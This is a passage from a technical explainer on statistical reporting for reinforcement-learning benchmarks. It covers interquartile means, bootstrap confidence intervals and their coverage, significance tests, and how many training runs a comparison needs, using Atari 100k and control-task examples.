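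The measure can also fail to rank three or more methods. Suppose X scores 3, 2 and 1 on three tasks, Y scores 2, 1 and 3, and Z scores 1, 3 and 2, with no variation between runs. X beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so each probability is 0.67.

The summaries of A and B, with the question that each one answers, are:

| Summary | Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
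| Mean | What is the expected score on a task chosen at random? | 0.71 | 2.09 |
| Median of task means | What is the average score on a task in the middle of the method's own range? | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| IQM | What is the average score without the best and worst quarters of runs? | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Optimality gap, target 1 | How far do runs fall short of the target on average? (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.41 |
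| Probability of improvement | How often does a run of this method beat a run of the other on the same task? | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Performance profile | What share of runs scores above each threshold? | curve | curve |

In real comparisons too, an aggregate score can rise substantially when a method does better on only some of the tasks. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, MeanQ-BBF reaches an IQM of 0.96 on Atari 100k, against 0.84 for BBF, the agent it builds on, but it does better on only 15 of the 26 games. A reader who saw only the IQM would expect improvement on more of the games.

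### What trimming hides

Trimming can remove whole tasks as well as outliers. A's four lowest scores all come from task 1, and its four highest come from task 4, apart from a tie at 1.0 that doesn't affect the result. The same is true of B, with no tie. The IQM therefore compares the agents only on tasks 2 and 3.

Suppose A had learned nothing on task 1 and scored 0 in all four runs. Its IQM and median would both still be 0.75. The mean would fall from 0.71 to 0.65, the optimality gap would rise from 0.31 to 0.38, and the mean of the worst quarter of runs would drop from 0.25 to 0. A's probability of improvement over B would fall from 0.66 to 0.47, which puts B slightly ahead. A researcher who reported only the IQM would miss that A had learned nothing on one task in four.

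This happens whenever tasks differ much more in difficulty than runs of the same task differ in score, which is common on Atari 100k. In the score distributions Agarwal and colleagues published for DER, runs on Seaquest end at about 0.01 or below, while runs on Krull mostly end between 0.8 and 3.2. DER's IQM is about 0.18, so small changes on either game don't affect it. The IQM may not rise when an agent makes the first real progress on the hardest games, so it is a poor guide for research on them.

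Trimming can also hide unreliable training. *SUN* (2026) compares exploration methods and reports that one variant ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its runs on the two hardest mazes collapse. The IQM discards those runs, while a task mean includes them. *SUN* presents this as an advantage of the IQM, which describes typical performance without being driven by either tail. That description is fair, but someone who can train only one agent also needs to know how often training collapses.

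The problem is worse on a single task, because every discarded score is a run of that task. A method could fail completely in almost a quarter of its runs and have the same IQM as if those runs had only scored lower than the rest. For a single task, Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting individual runs, and reporting *tolerance intervals* if each agent's behaviour matters. A tolerance interval estimates a range that contains a chosen share of all runs, such as 90%.

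### Bias and sampling error

If the IQM ignores so much, the median might seem no worse, since it ignores even more. The case for the IQM is mainly statistical. With few runs, the sample median is biased, which means that its average over many repeated experiments differs from the true median:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Median}(\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_M)\big] \ne \operatorname{Median}\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_M]\big) \quad \text{in general.}$$

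Suppose, for example, that an agent always scores 0.4 on one task and 1.0 on another, and scores either 0.1 or 0.9 on a third with equal probability. Its expected score on the third task is 0.5, which is also the true median of the three expected scores. With one run per task, the median is 0.4 when the third score is 0.1, and 0.9 when the third score is 0.9. It therefore averages 0.65, well above the true value. The average is too high because the task at 0.4 stops the median from falling any lower, while the task at 1.0 is too far up to stop it from rising to 0.9.

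With two runs per task, the average sample median is 0.575, so the bias halves. The direction of the bias depends on how the other tasks' scores are spaced. If the constant scores were 0 and 0.6 instead of 0.4 and 1.0, the bias would be downward. The sample mean is unbiased because it averages unbiased estimates.

On Atari 100k, the bias in the sample median is large enough to affect comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly sampled different numbers of runs from the 100 they had for each game, and averaged the sample medians for each number of runs. For SPR, the averages with 5 and 100 runs differed by 0.03, about 36% of SPR's lead of roughly 0.08 over DrQ(ε). The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so using the same number of runs for two methods does not cancel it.

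The IQM is also slightly biased, because chance affects where the two cuts fall, but most of the scores it averages lie well away from the cuts. When the number of runs increased from 3 to 100, SPR's average IQM changed by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for its median.

The IQM also varies less than the median from one experiment to the next. With five runs on each of 26 games, the median is the average of two games' mean scores, which together use 10 of the 130 scores. The IQM averages about half of the 130, so chance differences between runs cancel out more. Its confidence intervals are therefore narrower for the same amount of computation.

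Agarwal and colleagues also varied the share of scores they trimmed. They drew 20,000 sets of ten runs and measured the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. Trimming 25% gave a low error for every algorithm they tested. This result depends on the shape of the score distributions. The statistician John Tukey showed that trimmed means are more precise than the ordinary mean for heavy-tailed distributions but less precise for some others, including the normal distribution. Trimming could therefore increase the error on a benchmark with bounded, roughly symmetric scores.

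When the IQM has a small sampling error, a second experiment would probably give a similar value, but both values could leave out the same failure on the hardest tasks. The optimality gap and the mean of the worst quarter of runs count such failures, so reporting one of them beside the IQM makes up for its main omission without extra computation.

### Unequal numbers of runs

The formulas above assume N runs on every task, but crashes, deadlines and later additions often leave some tasks with more runs than others. The mean and median of task means still give every task the same weight, but pooling gives more weight to tasks with more runs because they supply more of the scores.

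Suppose A had 12 runs instead of 4 on task 4, with each score occurring three times as often. Simple pooling would then combine 24 scores and discard 6 from each end. The IQM would rise from 0.75 to 0.93 solely because the easiest task had extra runs.

Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv (2026), in *FERPO*, correct for this with weights. Their evaluation of a robot-control algorithm includes 22 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with between 7 and 20 runs each, 372 in total. Under simple pooling, a task with 20 runs would supply 5.4% of the scores and a task with 7 runs 1.9%. They give each run on task m, which has $n_m$ runs, the weight

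$$w_m = \frac{1}{M\,n_m}.$$

Every task then has a total weight of 1/22, or 4.5%. A run counts for 1/220 on a task with ten runs and for 1/440 on a task with twenty. The IQM is the weighted average of the scores that remain after sorting all the runs by score and removing a quarter of the total weight from each end. If a cut falls within a run's weight, only the remaining part of that weight counts. This method uses every run without duplicating any. In the example with 12 runs on task 4, the weighted IQM is 0.75 again.

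Another approach is to average before pooling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests Atari agents on modified games, and some games have more modifications than others. It averages the scores over each game's modifications, then computes the IQM over games and runs. Like weighting, this prevents games with many variants from dominating, but it measures something slightly different because it doesn't keep the variants' scores separate, as weighting does. If an agent fails on one variant and excels on another, their average is a middling score that may survive trimming even though neither original score would have.

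### The IQM as a property of a distribution

The true values of the mean and the median come from applying their formulas to expected scores instead of row averages. This definition does not work for the IQM, because the IQM of pooled runs depends on more than each task's expected score.

Suppose A's runs on task 2 had scored 0, 0, 1.2 and 1.2 instead of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The task mean is still 0.6, so A's overall mean and median do not change. The IQM rises from 0.75 to 0.79 because different runs now fall in the middle half. If these were the true score distributions for two versions of A, extra runs would not remove the difference. The IQM's true value therefore depends on the full distribution of scores on each task.

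Burushkina and Thomas (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, argue that researchers generally discuss the IQM as a sample statistic, a recipe for processing observed scores, and not as a parameter of a distribution, as they do the mean. They propose and justify a definition of the second kind. The integral formula for the IQM shows how such a definition can work. Choose a task at random, with equal probability for each, and train the method on it once. The resulting score has a distribution in which the chance of exceeding τ is

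$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > \tau),$$

where $X_m$ is the score of a random run on task m. The average of the middle half of this distribution is a fixed number that does not depend on how many runs anyone has carried out. The definition also gives a reason for weighting tasks equally when their run counts differ, since simple pooling would estimate the IQM of a distribution in which some tasks are more likely than others. And it makes statements about error precise: a sample IQM can be biased, and an interval can contain or miss the true IQM, only if that true IQM is a definite quantity. Burushkina and Thomas use their own definition to derive confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage, a guarantee that the usual bootstrap intervals lack.

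## Confidence intervals for aggregate scores

Researchers usually express the uncertainty in an aggregate score as a 95% confidence interval, a pair of limits around the point estimate. With few runs, different methods of computing the interval can give noticeably different limits, and the most common method gives intervals that are too narrow.

### What a 95% interval means

A confidence interval method computes two limits from a table of scores. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh runs, the limits would differ each time, and about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. Coverage describes a long series of intervals. As André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, any single interval either contains the true value or misses it.

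Coverage can be too low because the intervals are too narrow or centered on the wrong value. It can also be too high because the intervals are wider than necessary. A good method achieves its stated coverage with the narrowest possible intervals.

A 95% confidence interval contains the next experiment's estimate less than 95% of the time, because that estimate has an error of its own. If both estimates have normally distributed errors of the same size, the figure is about 83%.

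### The percentile stratified bootstrap

Nobody can afford to repeat a benchmark experiment thousands of times. The bootstrap imitates the repetition by drawing new tables from the runs already in hand. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the following version for aggregate scores:

1. For each task, draw N scores at random from that task's N scores, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
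2. Compute the aggregate score of the redrawn table.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 redraws for an aggregate score.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

The bootstrap is *stratified* because step 1 draws runs from each task separately. Drawing from the whole table at once would give some redraws too many runs from easy tasks and others too many from hard ones, which can't happen in a real repetition.

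For agent A of the two-agent example, whose IQM is 0.75, one redraw might be:

| Task | A's runs | One redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |

The middle eight of the 16 redrawn scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. They add up to 5.8, so the IQM of this redraw is 0.725.

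A computer would now repeat this 50,000 times, but the example is regular enough to solve exactly. In every redraw the middle eight scores are the ones from tasks 2 and 3. Each of them lies 0.1 below its task's mean with probability ¼, at the mean with probability ½, and 0.1 above it with probability ¼, which are the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads in two coin tosses. The IQM of a redraw is therefore

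$$0.75 + 0.0125\,(H - 8),$$

where H is the number of heads in 16 tosses. Three heads or fewer have a probability of 1.1%, and four or fewer 3.8%, so the 2.5th percentile is at four heads, which gives 0.70. By symmetry the upper limit is 0.80. Agent B's scores on tasks 2 and 3 have the same pattern around lower means, so its interval runs from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Coverage with few runs

Agarwal and colleagues tested the coverage of such intervals with the 200 runs per game that they had for DER. They drew 10,000 sets of K runs, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the aggregate score of all 200 runs. For both the median and the IQM, coverage was good with about ten or more runs per game. With three runs the intervals were too narrow, and they suggest that a researcher with so few runs might have to choose a confidence level above 95% to get 95% coverage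 in practice.

The test is limited to one algorithm on one benchmark. Its reference value also comes from the same 200 runs as the subsets, so confidence intervals from large subsets contain it too often. A set of 50 runs, for example, includes a quarter of the runs used for the reference. Agarwal and colleagues found coverage above 95% with 50 or more runs, which they attribute to error in the reference value. This effect is small with three or ten runs.

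With three runs on a single task, the bootstrap "95% interval" is just the range of the scores. The three scores can be redrawn with replacement in 27 equally likely ways. One of these, or 3.7%, draws the lowest score all three times, so the 2.5th percentile of the redrawn means is the lowest score. The upper limit is likewise the highest score. The interval therefore misses the true mean when all three scores fall on the same side of it. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, this happens with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so the interval's coverage is 75%.

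No interval that stays within the range of the observed runs can have higher coverage under these conditions. With five runs, the maximum is 93.75%, still below 95%. Skewed scores reduce coverage further. For the mean score on a single Atari 100k game, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals need at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games coverage was below 95% even with 30.

A suite of tasks removes the coarseness, because the redraws of 26 games combine in an enormous number of ways. It doesn't remove a second problem, which is that a few runs cluster more tightly around their own average than around the true one. The variance of the redrawn scores is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true variance. Since this happens on every task, the interval for the mean over the suite shrinks by the factor

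$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

If the aggregate score is roughly normal, the coverage that results is easy to work out:

| Runs per task | Width, relative to the correct width | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 94% |

These figures apply to the mean, but they agree with what Agarwal and colleagues observed for the median and the IQM. Under the same assumptions, a researcher with three runs per task would need to compute a 98.4% interval to get 95% coverage.

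With few runs, an interval can also shrink to zero width. André and colleagues warn that this happens when the samples give identical results, and that the interval then fails to reflect the uncertainty about unobserved cases. This can easily occur on a robot-arm task scored by success or failure. A method with an 80% chance of success per run will succeed in all five of five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the bootstrap will then report 100% success with a zero-width interval.

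### Student's t and other bootstraps

For a mean, the classical alternative is Student's t interval. On one task it is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{N-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the N scores, computed with N − 1 in the divisor. The multiplier $t_{N-1}$ allows for the error in s. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as N grows. Both adjustments widen the interval when runs are few, which is what the percentile bootstrap fails to do. A version for several tasks adds up the tasks' variances. For agent A's mean of 0.71 it gives limits of about 0.67 and 0.75, while the percentile bootstrap gives 0.68 and 0.74. The IQM over several tasks has no equally simple formula.

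The *studentised bootstrap*, or bootstrap t, estimates the multiplier from the data instead of taking it from the t table. For each redraw, it computes how many standard errors the redrawn estimate lies from the original one, then uses the percentiles of these ratios as the multipliers. This can correct for skewness, but every redraw needs its own standard error, which for the IQM usually means running a second bootstrap inside the first. On a single task with three runs, one redraw in nine consists of the same run three times, so its standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined.

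The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) bootstrap keeps the percentile method's sorted list but reads off different percentiles. The lower one is

$$\alpha_1 = \Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $z_0$ depends on the share of redraws that fall below the original estimate, so it corrects for bias. The number a corrects for skewness, and researchers usually estimate it by leaving out one score at a time. If both are zero, the formula returns 2.5% and the result is the ordinary percentile interval.

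In theory, BCa intervals become accurate faster than percentile intervals as samples grow, but Agarwal and colleagues found them less effective for DER with few runs. Of the four bootstrap methods they tried, the percentile method had the best coverage, and its intervals were still narrow. One likely reason for BCa's weaker results is that it has to estimate its two corrections from the same few scores.

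Tests in other fields do not favor a single method. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) describes a large test on a method for computing integrals, in which an interval failed a case if it contained the true mean in fewer than 927 of 1,000 repetitions. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 times, the bootstrap t 81 times and Student's t three times. The estimates in that test are nearly symmetric with heavy tails, which suits Student's t. For the mean of a skewed distribution, *Measures of Central Tendency for an Asymmetric Distribution, and Confidence Intervals* (Harrell, 2025) found that BCa was the most accurate method, though with 200 observations its upper limit was too low in 8.6% of cases, against a target of 2.5%. The normal-theory interval missed the target on both sides.

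Harrell also tested intervals for the pseudomedian (the median of the averages of all pairs of observations) and found them extremely accurate. Accurate intervals are easier to construct for a summary that extreme values barely affect, which favours the IQM over the mean on benchmarks such as Atari. This is a reason to expect the percentile bootstrap to do better on IQMs than its record on means suggests, though the direct evidence in reinforcement learning is still mostly the DER test.

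### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

All these bootstraps rely on the observed runs resembling the true distribution, which they may not do when there are few runs. A method has *guaranteed coverage* if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, for every sample size and every distribution in some broad class. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) uses the term in this sense for scores between 0 and 1. Burushkina and Thomas provide IQM intervals with this guarantee, and they know of no earlier method that does.

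General results about distributions show why a guarantee is possible for the IQM, and roughly what it costs. Take n independent scores from one distribution. By a classical inequality (Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz), there is a probability of at least 95% that the observed share of scores below x differs from the true share by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

for all x at once. The true distribution therefore lies in a band around the observed one. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) turns such bands into intervals for the median and for the distance between the quartiles, because limits on the shares are also limits on the quantiles. The IQM is an average of quantiles, so the same step works. If $\hat Q(u)$ is the score below which a share u of the sample lies, then

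$$2\int_{0.25}^{0.75}\hat Q(u-\varepsilon)\,du \;\le\; \text{IQM} \;\le\; 2\int_{0.25}^{0.75}\hat Q(u+\varepsilon)\,du.$$

With 100 runs, ε is 0.136. The lower limit is the average of the scores between roughly the 11th and 61st percentiles, and the upper limit is the average between the 39th and 89th.

With at least 30 scores, ε is below 0.25 and these limits stay within the range of the sample, so they need no assumption about how high a score can go. Guaranteed intervals for the mean, however, assume that scores have known bounds, because a very rare, enormous score could greatly raise the true mean without appearing in the sample. Even with that assumption, the intervals tend to be wide. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller write that the choice has historically been between unrealistic assumptions, such as normality, and much looser intervals.

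The IQM band also gives a wider interval than the ordinary large-sample method. If the scores of 100 runs on one task spread evenly between 0 and 1, the band's interval extends about 0.14 on either side of the IQM, compared with 0.08 for the large-sample interval. The scores in a benchmark table come from M different distributions, with a fixed number of runs from each, so a proof for draws from a single distribution doesn't automatically apply. A band that ignores which task a score came from also treats the gap between easy and hard tasks as chance variation. For agent A's 16 scores, such a band gives no finite limits, while the percentile bootstrap gives 0.70 to 0.80. More specialised constructions can be tighter, but with three to five runs per task, any valid guarantee has to allow for distributions that so few runs would fail to reveal.

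### What the interval leaves out

The stratified bootstrap redraws only runs, so the interval applies only to the same suite of tasks. To estimate how a method would do on a different set of tasks, a researcher can redraw the tasks as well. Agarwal and colleagues did this for the full-length Atari benchmark, where the agent MuZero had one run per game and Muesli had two, too few to redraw runs alone. The resulting intervals were much wider.

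For Agent A, redrawing runs gives the mean score an interval of 0.68–0.74. Redrawing its four task means with replacement instead widens the interval to 0.41–1.00, because some redraws consist mostly of the easiest task and others mostly of the hardest. This wider interval has a clear meaning only if the tasks resemble a random sample from a larger population, and benchmark designers rarely choose them that way.

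Hyperparameters are fixed too. Agarwal and colleagues state that their tools apply to performance after tuning. If a researcher tried 20 settings and kept the best, the interval shows how much results vary with that setting, but not whether a second search would have found one as good. The interval also doesn't correct the upward bias from reporting the best of several settings or checkpoints. With best-checkpoint scores, for example, more runs would narrow the interval around a value that is too high.

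### Uncertainty about an average and spread between runs

A confidence interval for an average score narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of runs, N, increases, but the runs still vary as much as before. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that training is reliable, and Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that papers that report only intervals encourage readers to think it does.

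Their evidence comes from 100 runs of PPO and 100 of SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks. A run's score is its average return over the whole of training. On the task of swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. Suppose, for simplicity, that 30 runs score 0 and the other 70 score 800. The mean is 560, with a 95% confidence interval from about 490 to 630, and no run falls inside that interval. The standard deviation does not help much, because the range within one standard deviation of the mean, 193 to 927, still leaves out every failed run.

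The standard deviation summarises spread well when scores are roughly normal, but only about 32% of Tanaka and Mahmood's score distributions passed a test of normality. They propose a statistic based on percentiles, the *min-max IPR-90*:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{P_{95} - P_{5}}{\text{max} - \text{min}} \times 100\%,$$

where $P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores on one task, and the maximum and minimum are those of the task. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the simplified pendulum example has an IPR-90 of 80%. As a rule of thumb they regard 5% as reasonable, because that was the highest value in their supervised-learning experiments.

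The statistic is useful for comparing network designs because a change can make training more reliable without raising the average much. Tanaka and Mahmood found that layer normalisation, combined with normalising the signals in the second-to-last layer, reduced the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC. The spread was also smaller for SAC than for PPO, but PPO trained for ten million steps and SAC for one million, so the difference may reflect the length of training as well as the algorithm.

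IPR-90 has limitations too. It excludes the worst 5% of runs, so a method that fails once in 25 runs can look perfectly steady. It also needs many runs, because five runs include none of the worst tenth of the distribution about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and their observed range usually understates the spread. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which account for this by being wider when there are few runs. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, 46 runs are needed for the range from the lowest score to the highest to contain at least 90% of the distribution with 95% confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals harder to interpret than a plain percentile range. The simpler statistic loses little with their 100 runs, but with five runs the extra width is the most important information for a reader.

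Discarding failed runs before computing any of these figures would defeat their purpose. Animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers, which Patterson and colleagues note is justified by geneticists having identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Researchers who train agents have no such knowledge about why a run failed.

### Intervals for the difference between two methods

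Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their intervals overlap. Intervals that are well apart do indicate a difference. Overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equal, because the check demands too much. For the intervals to separate, the gap between the estimates must exceed the sum of the two half-widths. But both methods are unlikely to err by that much in opposite directions at once. If both half-widths are h and the errors are independent, the half-width for the difference is not 2h but

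$$\sqrt{h^2 + h^2} \approx 1.41\,h.$$

Any gap between 1.41h and 2h comes with overlapping intervals even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Bootstrapping the difference between the two aggregate scores avoids this problem. Each redraw resamples A's runs within each task, independently resamples B's runs in the same way, and subtracts one aggregate score from the other. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the limits of the 95% confidence interval. The draws for A and B are independent even when both methods used the same seeds, because sharing a seed hardly makes two runs on a GPU more alike.

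The IQMs of agents A and B differ by 0.10. A's interval is 0.70 to 0.80 and B's is 0.60 to 0.70, so the two meet at 0.70. The bootstrap interval for the difference is about 0.025 to 0.175, which excludes zero. If B had scored 0.02 higher in every run on tasks 2 and 3, its interval would be 0.62 to 0.72 and would overlap A's, but the interval for the difference would be 0.005 to 0.155 and would still exclude zero. A lower limit that close to zero is not very reliable here, because intervals from four runs per task are somewhat too narrow.

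On Atari 100k with five runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues reported confidence intervals of 0.01 to 0.21 for the improvement in the median from DER to DrQ(ε), and −0.09 to 0.18 for the improvement from DrQ to SPR. The second interval contains zero but also improvements larger than many papers report, so it doesn't show whether SPR has a higher median than DrQ.

A probability of improvement of 0.5, rather than zero, indicates no difference. To compare more than two methods, researchers can rank them in every redraw and report how often each comes first, second and so on.

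### The dispute over significance tests

A significance test reduces the same comparison to a decision. Welch's t-test, for example, divides the difference between two means on one task by its standard error,

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/N_A + s_B^2/N_B}},$$

and converts the result into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were equal. By convention a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer give guidelines for such tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), and their earlier *How Many Random Seeds?* works out how many runs a test needs. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and recommend intervals instead.

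Part of their objection is that readers take "not significant" to mean "no difference", which is especially misleading when there are few runs. Suppose a researcher trains two methods three times each on one task and applies a rank test, which uses only the order of the six scores. Even if all three runs of one method beat all three of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so no result could be significant at the usual 0.05 level. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from Atari 100k, where SPR's improvement over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. With many runs, readers can make the opposite error, because a difference too small to matter in practice can be significant.

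The case for tests is that someone choosing between two methods needs a rule, and a threshold set in advance limits how often the rule will find a difference where none exists. An interval leaves the judgement to the reader, who may want the new method to win. The test's protection depends on its assumptions and on running only one test. If two identical methods are compared separately on 26 games at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 74%. Colas and colleagues' guidelines concern comparisons on a single task, where a test fits best. Agarwal and colleagues want to compare methods across a whole suite, and one interval around the aggregate difference avoids the problem of 26 separate tests.

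Confidence intervals and significance tests are closely related mathematically. A 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives p below 0.05, so anyone who reads an interval only to check for zero is running a significance test. Agarwal and colleagues do something similar when they call a result statistically significant if the probability of improvement is above 0.5 and its interval excludes 0.5. An interval also shows the plausible size of the effect. Intervals of 0.01 to 0.21 and 0.10 to 0.12 both indicate significant improvements, but only the second gives a researcher a good idea of how much the new method gains. Switching to intervals does not make the evidence stronger. If three runs per task produce intervals that are too narrow, tests based on them will give significant results too often.

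## How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect and how much runs of the same method vary. *Power* is the probability that an experiment finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means they would miss a true difference of that size one time in five.

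### The sample-size rule

Suppose a researcher trains two methods N times each on one task. The scores of both methods have a standard deviation of σ, and the true means differ by δ. The difference between the two sample means then has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}.$$

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around δ, and it exceeds this threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for N, with d = δ/σ as the standardised difference, gives

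$$N = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per method by the rule | Runs per method for a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The last column is slightly higher because the rule treats σ as known, but researchers estimate it from the same few runs. This matters most for large differences. With four runs per method, a t-test detects a difference of two standard deviations about 65% of the time, not 80%.

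The rule also assumes that runs are independent, that their averages are roughly normal, and that both methods' scores have the same variance. If the variances differ, $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$ replaces $2\sigma^2$. The rule covers only a single comparison. A researcher who tests 26 games separately, and lowers the significance level to 0.05/26 to avoid false positives, needs about 31 runs per game instead of 16 to detect a difference of one standard deviation.

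Too few runs can also exaggerate the improvements that are significant. With five runs per method, the observed means must differ by at least 1.46 estimated standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is one standard deviation, the experiment misses it about 70% of the time and usually overestimates it when it detects an improvement.

### Checks on real training runs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer apply a power calculation to two variants of the actor-critic algorithm DDPG on HalfCheetah. One variant explores by adding noise to its actions, the other by adding noise to its network's weights. Five runs of each gave mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The means were therefore about 1.2 standard deviations apart, but Welch's t-test gave p = 0.10. They calculated that a comparison with five runs of each variant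 would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs of each would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs of each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

Those percentages are for a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. Given the same standard deviations, the more common two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, and it would need about 13 runs to reach 80% power.

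The least reliable input to any such calculation is the standard deviation, which researchers usually estimate from a small pilot experiment. Estimates from five runs vary widely and are slightly too low on average. Colas and colleagues consider an estimate that is 40% too low, which is about one standard deviation below the average estimate. A researcher who used it to plan for detecting a difference of 0.9 true standard deviations would choose seven runs instead of the 17 that the one-sided test requires. The error is this large because the number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation.

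They also measured how often tests find a difference where there is none. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and tested them against each other. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero about 10% of the time. They had already come across a false positive by accident, when two sets of five DDPG runs with identical code and settings differed with p = 0.031.

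They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap on a single task, a significance level below 5%, at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs than the formula prescribes. Most published experiments use fewer than 20 runs, so few researchers will follow this advice in full. Their later guide, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compares the false positive rates and power of several tests, using simulated data and real runs of SAC and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, on HalfCheetah.

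### Run counts on Atari 100k

Most published results on Atari 100k came from three or five runs per game, and a few from 10 or 20. Many researchers believed that 20 or 30 would be enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their 100 runs per game that comparing medians takes 50 to 100 runs.

One way to test how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of known size is to take two sets of N runs of the same algorithm, raise all the scores in one set by a fixed percentage, and compare the medians. In a test with the algorithm SPR, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took 100. When both sets were left unchanged, deviations of 20% were still possible with 100 runs.

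That last figure is consistent with the others if it describes the full width of the interval, which would then extend 10% on either side. Width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so with 25 runs the interval would extend 20% on either side, just narrow enough to detect a 25% improvement. But an improvement about as large as the margin of error reaches significance in only about half of all experiments. Reaching 80% power would take roughly twice as many runs, about 50 for the larger improvement and 200 for the smaller one.

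Agarwal and colleagues plot the corresponding intervals for the IQM and conclude that it can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs than the median, though they don't give a number. If the IQM's interval is half as wide as the median's, it needs a quarter of the runs. With about ten runs per game, the IQM's interval has good coverage but can still be too wide to separate two methods.

### Many tasks with few runs each

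Five runs per game can be enough for an aggregate score because chance differences on different games partly cancel out. If a method improves the mean score on each of M equally noisy tasks by d standard deviations, the number of runs per task needed to detect the average improvement is

$$N = \frac{15.7}{M d^2}.$$

Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation takes 63 runs on a single game. If the improvement is that large on each of 26 games, the required number falls to 2.4 runs per game, so three are enough.

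Those three runs provide almost no evidence about any one game. On each game, a t-test would detect the improvement less than 10% of the time, so only about two of the 26 games would show a significant difference even though the method is better on all of them. The method would also appear worse on several games by chance. Readers who use a table of per-game scores to explain where a method helps are therefore mostly interpreting noise.

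Pooling games also makes an improvement on a single game hard to detect. Suppose a method gains two standard deviations on one game and nothing on the other 25. The average gain is 0.08 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 102 runs per game. Six runs on the one improved game would be enough if the researcher had chosen that game in advance. Methods for hard exploration problems often help on only a few games, so an aggregate over the whole suite is likely to miss their benefit.

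### Interval width as runs accumulate

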